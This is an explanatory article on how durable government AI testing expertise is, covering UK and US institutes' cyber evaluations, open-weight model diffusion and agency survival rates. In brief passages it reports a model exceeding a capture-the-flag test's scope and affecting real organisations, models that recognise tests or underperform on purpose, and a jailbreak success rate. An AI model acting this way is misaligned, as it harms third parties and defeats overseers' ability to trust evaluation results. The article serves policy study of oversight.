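# Government technical expertise in AI: how well it lasts and what protects it

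## What is government technical expertise in AI, and how can its durability be judged?

Government technical expertise in artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's own capacity to examine AI systems. It consists of engineers and scientists on the public payroll, the software and computing power they use, and their working relationships with the companies that build the systems. In 2023, the United Kingdom set up the first public body devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other governments followed. Supporters often argue that such teams are a lasting investment because people who understand the technology remain useful after laws expire and ministers leave. Testing that claim against the record requires first defining what would have to last.

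The best-known evaluation teams work in institutes that governments created to test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the American centre inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Others work in agencies with older and broader missions. NIST's description of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as the American centre is now called, lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners in evaluations.

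Some technical civil servants mainly advise ministers or enforce the law. Jade Leung combined an advisory post with a testing post until the end of September 2026, as the British prime minister's adviser on AI and the UK institute's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the European Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds for its AI Office. The office enforces the EU's AI Act for the most general models.

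Governments acted in 2023 because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, took them by surprise. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT gave the new institute the mission of minimising surprise from further advances. Its reasons for creating the institute were mostly practical. AI companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and no outsider could verify their results. Tests that touched on national security needed secret knowledge that only governments hold, and ministers could not write good rules for a technology they understood poorly. In the United States, leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models with a new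 division of the Commerce Department, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Such a promise is of little use unless someone in government can understand the details.

### One evaluation, from access to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example to follow from start to finish.

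Anthropic let UK AISI test the model before deployment, but such access rarely lasts long. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said staff have a short window to learn as much as they can and then write their report. Partly for this reason, the institute committed early to automated tests, which staff can prepare before a model arrives.

The staff then had to decide what to measure. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps together, so the institute also built a cyber range, a simulated network, called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from first reconnaissance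 to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words that the model reads or writes). It completed the range three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

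A generalist official could have copied those numbers into a briefing but would have found it harder to interpret them. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The staff had seen that it got stuck on the range's ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Someone who saw only the result could easily have concluded that the model lacked that ability. UK AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed both ranges, so the staff's cautious reading was right.

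The success on "The Last Ones" also needed careful interpretation, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, and that nobody yet knew how it would perform against good defences. The report ended with advice to ordinary organisations on security updates, access controls and logging.

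Testers must also judge how large a token budget to allow. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the institute has since warned that tests with smaller budgets can understate what a model can do, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The other is how to keep the test from doing harm, and the specialists have made mistakes here too. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone beyond the scope of a capture-the-flag test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that staff had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time. On 1 October UK AISI described the security changes it had made since and the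 work that remained.

### The main bodies

The UK institute was the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Most of these bodies meet in an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The Japanese institute, J-AISI (2026), lists ten members, which do not include India: those seven countries, the EU, Australia and Kenya.

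Staff figures for these bodies are hard to compare because they count different things. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff of all kinds, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Japan's latest firm figure is roughly 30, from late 2025, when a government draft called for doubling it immediately (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*). The prime minister has since spoken of a number closer to 200, following the British model (JD Supra, *Post Election Japan*).

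| Body | Set up | Parent body | Latest staff or budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million a year, according to ABC News in November 2026 |
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023, out of a taskforce from earlier that year | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million a year and 100+ technical staff, according to UK AISI in mid-2026 |
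| EU: AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | 140+ staff, 40+ of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Innovation Platform Agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Roughly 30 staff in late 2025, according to Asia News Network |

The British institute's parent department may already have changed. In October 2026 the government published a speech by its AI minister, Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, under the heading of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November the institute's website still listed the older department.

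### Chokepoints, diffusion and the gap between a rule and its application

Arguments about how long an AI policy can work often use the term "chokepoint", which means a point in the making or supply of AI that few actors control, so that a rule applied there reaches most of the activity. For example, when a company keeps a model on its own servers, every user's requests pass through its machines, so an order to refuse help with computer break-ins covers them all.

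The chokepoint disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download a copy, remove the safeguards and run it privately. UK AISI describes this loss of control as permanent.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers and users over time. Results on the range "The Last Ones" show an example. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed the range. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within days. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed the range in one of ten attempts.

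Despite one success, Kimi K3 still trailed the most capable American models, averaging 17 steps to their 28.5. But the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

A government can have a rule without the capacity to apply it, and vice versa. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can take over a company's network unaided. A legislator can draft that sentence quickly, but to apply it, somebody has to build a test network, choose the token budget, run the model and explain to a court why three successes in ten attempts do or do not amount to "can".

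The UK institute began with technical capacity but no rules to enforce. DSIT said in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The EU has rules, but after the news about Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether it had the technical capacity to enforce them on advanced models. He asked months before the Commission's full powers over those models began in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied with the headcount in the table. The two units closest to enforcement had 71 people between them when the new powers began, with about 40 more posts due in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

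### Nine measures of durability

No single gauge shows whether a government's expertise has lasted. Nine measures, taken separately, come closer, and they can move in opposite directions.

1. **Name.** Does the body still exist under the title it started with? Anyone can check this, and it reveals the least. The US institute has had three names since 2023.
2. **Legal basis.** A body that rests on an act of the legislature needs another act to abolish it, whereas one that rests on a minister's decision can end with the next minister's. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the American centre into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is still a long way from a statute.
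3. **Budget.** The useful figure is money per year, with the number of years attached. The additional £120 million for the UK institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) would nearly double its annual funding if spread over two years. Over five years it would add about a third.
4. **Headcount.** This means technical people in post, as distinct from total staff and from posts that a government has merely announced. In May 2024 the Commission said its AI Office would open that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The European Commission afterwards gave the figure as more than 125, and by 2026 it was back to 140.
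5. **Leadership.** How long do directors stay, and is the post permanent? The American centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The UK institute had an interim director in mid-2026 and two directors by November, when they signed a letter to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.
6. **Mission.** A body can keep its staff while its purpose changes around them. NIST now includes among the American centre's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is work for diplomats as much as for testers.
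7. **Access to models.** Testers need something to test, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily can stop. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.
8. **Freedom to publish.** Can the staff release a finding that embarrasses a company or their own government? By November 2026 the American centre had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported.
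9. **Influence on decisions.** Does a finding change what a developer, a minister or a regulator does? This is the hardest to observe, since people who take decisions seldom explain what moved them. In *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) the Cabinet Office called for mechanisms to carry evaluation results into guidelines and the work of ministries. It evidently did not expect this to happen by itself.

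An organisation's name, legal basis and budget mostly show whether the organisation itself has survived. Its headcount, leadership and access are closer measures of whether its skills have survived. Its freedom to publish helps show whether it is still independent, and its mission and influence help show whether it has kept its purpose.

Skills also go out of date, and none of the nine captures this well. In early 2024 the best models could barely manage beginner-level cyber tasks. Two years later, UK AISI warned that cyber ranges without active defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. A team that kept all its engineers but still ran its 2024 tests would learn almost nothing from them, even though the team would look intact.

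An office's headcount and budget can hold steady while it loses most of its technical expertise, as an invented case shows. A science ministry opens an AI Testing Office with 50 staff, of whom 40 are engineers, a budget of 20 million a year, and agreements to test three developers' models before release. After an election, a new minister with no interest in the subject freezes pay but leaves the office's name, statute and budget unchanged. Within 18 months, 34 of the engineers have left for industry, and the office has replaced them with events and communications staff. Two of the developers stop sending models because nobody there could test them in time. The annual report still shows 50 employees and an unchanged budget, although only six of those employees can do the testing.

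Now suppose the minister instead abolishes the office in the first week. The national cybersecurity agency hires 36 of the 40 engineers, takes over their test ranges and signs new agreements with all three developers within two months. The next model would still be tested on time, even though a register of public bodies would list the AI Testing Office as abolished.

Real cases are rarely clear-cut. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the American centre to the White House. The centre would keep its name but lose some of its most senior people, who might then work closer to where decisions are made.

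## Why might expertise stay useful when rules lose their force?

A rule about AI has to attach a duty to something officials can find and count. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody had used that much computation on a model before, according to Lawfare, and only a few companies could afford to. The drafters assumed that dangerous models would be expensive to train, so they could base the duty on computation without having to define a dangerous model.

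A threshold of this kind can stop working while its wording stays the same. If a developer learns to reach the same level of ability with a tenth of the computation, its models drop below the threshold and it no longer has to report them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this the "governance misspecification problem", in which a legal rule relies on a stand-in for what matters and the stand-in fails. A rule can also end, as Biden's order did when President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

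Diffusion weakens a rule more slowly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist, and who has them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited Kimi K3 as an example in *Import AI 465* (2026). He wrote that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that keep their models under their own control. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A law that binds only American developers does not cover this use.

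A team of testers depends less on any one chokepoint than a rule does. Engineers who can build a simulated network, run a model against it and interpret the result can do this with a model from Beijing or San Francisco. When a rule no longer covers the activity that worries ministers, those engineers can find out how far the activity has spread and how much time is left to prepare for it. This justifies investing in the team only if its skills and tools carry over to the new problem and the team still exists when the problem arises.

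### Where the argument comes from

Before the institutes existed, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure AI systems continuously instead of calling in experts whenever something surprised them. They wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves so that the results would feed into policy more directly. The work would also train public servants who could then advise other departments in ways nobody could plan for, and it would give governments their own measuring tools, which they could reuse "for different purposes".

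Their best evidence came from face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Researchers outside NIST ran the project, but they built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier with public money. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups.

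Whittlestone and Clark also expected a government function to outlast a project at a company or think tank. They offered no evidence for this claim, which is the weakest part of the argument. They were more careful about the risk that a government would fund a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers. They advised starting with small projects for a named official who needed the answer.

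Later writers turned the proposal into an alternative to early regulation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) argues that AI changes faster than the policy cycle, so early rules rest on projections, but waiting for full evidence may mean waiting for a disaster. It recommends that the US government build the capacity to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. Jennifer Pahlka made a related case in a 2024 essay for the Niskanen Center, though her subject was the government's own use of AI. She argued that safeguards that look sensible on paper can work very differently inside a bureaucracy, so governments should put more effort into competence and less into mandates.

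Winter and Bullock give the fullest version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They propose that governments hold back from heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, in case very powerful AI arrives. The reasoning is similar to that for buying a financial option. Nobody knows which rules will be needed, but almost any good rule will need informed people to write and apply it. Assembling those people takes years, and taxpayers pay for it, but it hardly burdens innovation.

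Those who favour government capacity also recommend several rules, including reporting requirements for developers, legal protection for whistleblowers and authority for the government to gather information. Egan and colleagues likewise ask officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing fails. The disagreement is therefore about which rules should come first, and those who favour capacity want rules that inform the government before rules that restrict developers.

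Bullock (2026) responds to objections from two sides. People who are confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm will find the programme too weak, and he replies only that it is still better than the status quo. Libertarians will object that a government equipped to regulate will see reasons to do so everywhere. Bullock concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. He still expects companies to benefit, because public demand for regulation may surge, and a competent regulator would then target its rules better than an ignorant one. That is a reasonable bet, but libertarians who think the capacity to regulate itself creates the demand have no reason to accept it.

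Others accept the need for expertise but would put it outside government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that competing private bodies would cope better than a single public regulator. Its first reason is that governing AI will probably require bold use of new technology, including advanced AI itself. It does not treat the difficulty of hiring specialists as unique to government. Still, someone in government would have to judge whether the private bodies were any good. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, argues that with only about five leading developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry that does not exist yet.

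### A toy model of a rule and a team

A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on survival. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a rule or a team brings a benefit of v each year for as long as it lasts. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits are marked down. Let h be the hazard rate, roughly the chance that a rule or team that still exists will end within the next year. A benefit t years away has a present value of v × e^(−rt), and the chance that the rule or team lasts long enough to provide it is e^(−ht). Adding up v × e^(−(r+h)t) over all future time gives a total value of v/(r+h), so the risk of ending lowers the total just as an equal increase in the discount rate would.

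Suppose r = 0.05. A rule with v = 10 and h = 0.30 lasts a little over three years on average and is worth 10/0.35, or about 28.6. A team with v = 6 and h = 0.10 lasts ten years on average and is worth 6/0.15, or 40. The team is worth more in total, even though it does less good each year.

The team's lead over the rule is fragile. The team is worth more only while its hazard rate stays below 0.16, a rate that corresponds to an average life of just over six years. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether real teams last longer than that. Better drafting could also put the rule ahead, if it cut the rule's hazard rate below 0.20.

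Lawmakers can write rules that stay useful for longer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A large company is easier to identify than a dangerous model, and it changes less from month to month. Winter and Bullock want legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Neither approach helps much against a model that a foreign company has already published, and updating definitions requires people who can tell when they are out of date.

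The formula also leaves out money. A rule costs the government little until somebody enforces it, but a team needs salaries every year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It estimated that the American institute would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. The team's v should be net of these costs. The formula also assumes that the two hazards are unrelated, but a new government might repeal the rule and close the team in the same month.

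This argument's most serious omission is that rules and expert teams make each other more valuable. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age (2026)* gives the example of Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital. Banks had to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to assess whether the models worked, and the consequences became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in a proposed American framework for AI. The framework would require evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, but developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The think tank says the requirement would therefore bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

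Government technical teams also need rules. A committee of the US House of Representatives warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, as the House Homeland Security Committee recalls, and removing it later cost billions. Someone in government had understood the problem, but the warning wasn't binding. Government experts also depend on rules for information. *The Closing Window (2026)*, on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that unless developers have to report what their systems can do, one of them could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

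To adjust the toy numbers for this, suppose that 8 of the rule's 10 units a year depend on a team that can check compliance. Without a team, the rule is worth only 2/0.35, or about 5.7. The other 8 units arrive only while both the rule and the team survive, so they are worth 8/(0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10), or about 17.8. A government that already has the team therefore gains about 23.5 from adding the rule, roughly four times what the rule would be worth alone. On these numbers, it makes more sense to ask whether capacity or rules are missing than to ask which is better.

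### What the institutes did when the problem changed

Both institutes began by testing closed models from companies that had agreed to cooperate. Chinese open-weight models posed a different problem because their developers had made no such agreement and nobody could recall the models after release.

The UK institute responded by measuring how far open models trail closed ones, which anyone planning around the delay needs to know. If the gap is six months, defenders have roughly six months to prepare before a new ability becomes available without safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner had called such an interval an "adaptation buffer" and argued that using it well was more realistic than trying to stop the spread. A post for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar case for resilience,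 arguing that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model attempted 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, five times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The paper then compared each model's release date with that of the closed model with the most similar scores. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

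The delay was longer on the cyber range "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, matching a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. The staff gave these results less weight because they had only a few ranges. They also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

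Together these results produced the estimate of four to seven months. The earlier estimate, six to ten months, came from the institute's own unpublished tests. Staff had since expanded the set of short tasks to 96, but for this study they went back to 70 so that they could compare new models with old ones. A team hired in the summer of 2026 could have measured the gap, but it would have had no earlier data of its own to show that the gap was shrinking.

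The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and it probably slightly understates those of the open models, because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance. It also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Price matters as well as delay. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

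The American institute changed direction more sharply, and on political orders. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, refocused it on national security and foreign AI and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration called on CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI has since produced a series of assessments.

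| Published | Model | What the staff compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | Behind on almost every benchmark, and much easier to hijack or misuse |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus tests of security and safeguards | Similar overall to a model from December 2025, and on cyber to one from February 2026 |
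| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Writing exploits, and "The Last Ones" | Ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the best American models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was partly a political document and opens with Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates", but its measurements were specific enough for others to check. For example, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

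The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows more clearly what technical staff add. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as capable as American models two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance and included some with unpublished questions, which a developer could not have trained on. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI's staff built, they scored 44% and 60%. Across all the tests, the model performed like one from eight months earlier, whereas an official relying on the company's report would have put the lag at two months.

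CAISI combined different tests into one scale using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the DeepSeek model should succeed about 7% of the time.

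This method helps expertise last because it keeps old results in use after the tests behind them have become too easy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) still counts earlier models' scores on tests that the staff list as "historical". In July, the staff reused eight of the nine benchmarks from May. They dropped a test of abstract reasoning and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

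CAISI also used the UK institute's software, Inspect, to test both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and to rebuild ExploitBench. It downloaded the models' weights from a public website and ran them on servers it controlled, so neither company had to give permission. It then reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. Publishing the weights weakens any rule that depends on the developer's control, but it also lets testers work without voluntary access agreements. This suits the original proposal by Whittlestone and Clark, who had imagined governments testing what any customer could obtain.

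Both institutes rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. Their agreement is reassuring because they used different tasks, although they shared software and so could share some errors. For Kimi K3, they pooled their work and published within a week of its release. Their joint assessment used the British range and the American scoring method. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20.

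That result soon became relevant to another dispute. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Kimi K3's developer of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would be strong in general but weak at exploits. Kimi K3 fit that pattern, which is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it.

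The skills carried over, but not very far. Testing a Chinese model's hacking ability is close to testing an American one's, and the record does not show that the same engineers could turn to robotics or the labour market. The institutes could also do less with their findings. When testers find a weak safeguard in a closed model, the developer can repair it for every user, but with GLM-5.2 the institutes could only warn people. There was some demand for the warnings. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators were seeking more information about advanced AI in June 2026, when Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK institute, put the gap between open-source and frontier models at five to seven months.

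The public record is also selective. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The July assessments of Chinese models still came out. Outsiders can therefore judge how well the staff adapted to the work the administration wanted to show, but they can tell much less about the staff's other work.

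### Dated skills, models that recognise tests, and short timelines

Knowledge of AI goes out of date unusually fast. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Doubling every 4.7 months means an almost sixfold increase in a year. IFP was surely too optimistic when it wrote that CAISI's tests, once built, could run for many years without major updates. In the July assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models compared scored between 95% and 100% on each of the three mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

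In the toy model, a team whose usefulness shrinks at a rate d is worth v/(r+h+d). A team that never renewed its tests and lost half its usefulness every year would be worth about 7 instead of 40, far less than the rule. The counterargument is that the lasting skill is making tests, and that any particular test will need replacing. CAISI's staff built PortBench and adopted ExploitBench as older tests wore out, which gives this some support. But it holds only if the people who know how to make tests stay and somebody keeps paying for new ones.

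Another problem is that advanced models increasingly note in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is little evidence of how it will behave in use. A model might also fail on purpose to hide an ability. More engineers of the same kind would not solve this, because the tests themselves have become less reliable.

A model's beliefs about the test setting affect tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting, but failures and good conduct could mislead. CAISI reproduces developers' scores, which would catch a model that did badly only when the government tested it. Where the weights are public, researchers can also examine the model's internal workings or retrain it, and the UK institute has a team for this kind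 of research. These checks don't solve the problem, but a rule that makes release depend on passing an evaluation has the same weakness, and without technical staff the government might not find out.

The objection from short timelines is more fundamental, because it applies even if expertise does outlast rules. If the decisive years for AI are 2027 and 2028, a team that would still be useful in 2040 has no advantage over a rule that will be obsolete by 2030.

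In the toy model, this means counting only the benefits of the first T years, which multiplies each value by 1 − e^(−(r+h)T). Over two years, the rule is worth 14.4 and the team 10.4. The team is worth more only when T exceeds about seven years. So anyone who expects the important decisions within two years should give little weight to the claim that expertise outlasts rules, even if it is true.

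Such a person still has a reason to value an existing team. Over the same two years, that team would bring 10.4, compared with about 8.0 for a rule that takes a year to pass and 5.3 for a new team that takes a year to hire. Winter and Bullock stress these delays, arguing that a government that starts to build capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably build it too late to use. On a short timeline, then, the case for expertise depends on having it ready. The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 within a week supports that case better than any forecast of how long the institutes will last.

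An existing team may still not be ready where it is needed. When Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, the United States had had a testing institute for more than two years. The White House still had to improvise a task force, according to IFP, and weeks after the release the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks had no access to the model.

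## How long have government bodies and technical units lasted in the past?

In the toy model, the team was worth more than the rule only while its hazard rate stayed below 16% a year. Political scientists have counted how often real government bodies end, and their figures imply rates from about 0.3% to a little over 5% a year, all well below 16%. This favours the team, but governments can lose expertise at a different rate from the one at which organisations end.

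### Two counts of American agencies

The low figure comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, whose book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) started the debate. Kaufman listed 175 bodies that existed inside the US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the share of bodies that survive 50 years is e^(−50h). Setting this equal to 148/175 gives an h of about 0.0034, or 0.3% a year. At that rate, the average body would last about 300 years.

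Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the *United States Government Manual* to list the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of the 426 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a total of about 6,550 years, so they ended at an average rate of 3.8% a year, eleven times Kaufman's rate.

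Much of the gap comes from which bodies were studied. Every body on Kaufman's first list had already survived until 1923, and many did core state work that no government was likely to drop. Kaufman admitted that this tilted his sample towards continuity, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. Kaufman also looked only inside the executive departments, where bodies may be safer than independent agencies.

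His method also missed short-lived bodies. One that opened in 1934 and closed in 1943 would appear on neither the 1923 list nor the 1973 one. There were many such bodies. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations that date from 1933 to 1936, the first years of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. More than half (54%) lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

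The fair way to state Kaufman's result is 27 endings among 175 agencies. Lewis summarises it as 27 among 421, which makes the agencies look even more durable. That total includes 246 younger agencies that Kaufman counted because they existed in 1973, so none of them could have shown up as an ending.

Kaufman and Lewis also defined the end of a body differently. Kaufman counted a body as surviving as long as it kept an unbroken organisational boundary. Lewis didn't count a simple change of name or a wholesale move to a larger agency as an ending. But he counted a body as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the same work.

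A count of closed agencies doesn't show whether the government kept their experts. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. More than 1,200 people at the Bureau of Mines lost their jobs, and most of its work stopped. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

The opposite error, counting a defunct agency as surviving, is harder to correct. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalysed the same data and chose not to count agencies as closed when budget cuts had left them effectively defunct. They thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure. A testing office that had lost most of its engineers would therefore still count as surviving in their figures.

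Differing definitions also explain much of the disagreement in later work. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 studies and ordered them by how broadly they defined the end of an organisation. Researchers interested in political control tended to count more events as endings, sometimes including a change of name, while those interested in the organisations themselves tended to count fewer. Among the studies with broad definitions, the highest share of endings was in Britain, where 109 of 153 government agencies ended within 23 years.

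Kuipers and colleagues calculated a yearly rate for each study by dividing the share of bodies that ended by the number of years, which gives 3.1% for the British agencies. This understates the yearly risk to a surviving agency, because the number of agencies that could still end shrinks over time. If 44 of 153 agencies remain after 23 years, the constant hazard rate is 5.4% a year, and it is higher if some of the agencies started partway through that period.

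The table also includes the 142 independent US agencies that Boin, Kofman and colleagues followed from 1933 to 2011 in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016). For the three middle rows, the rate is the number of endings divided by the bodies' combined years of existence. The first and last rows assume a constant hazard rate.

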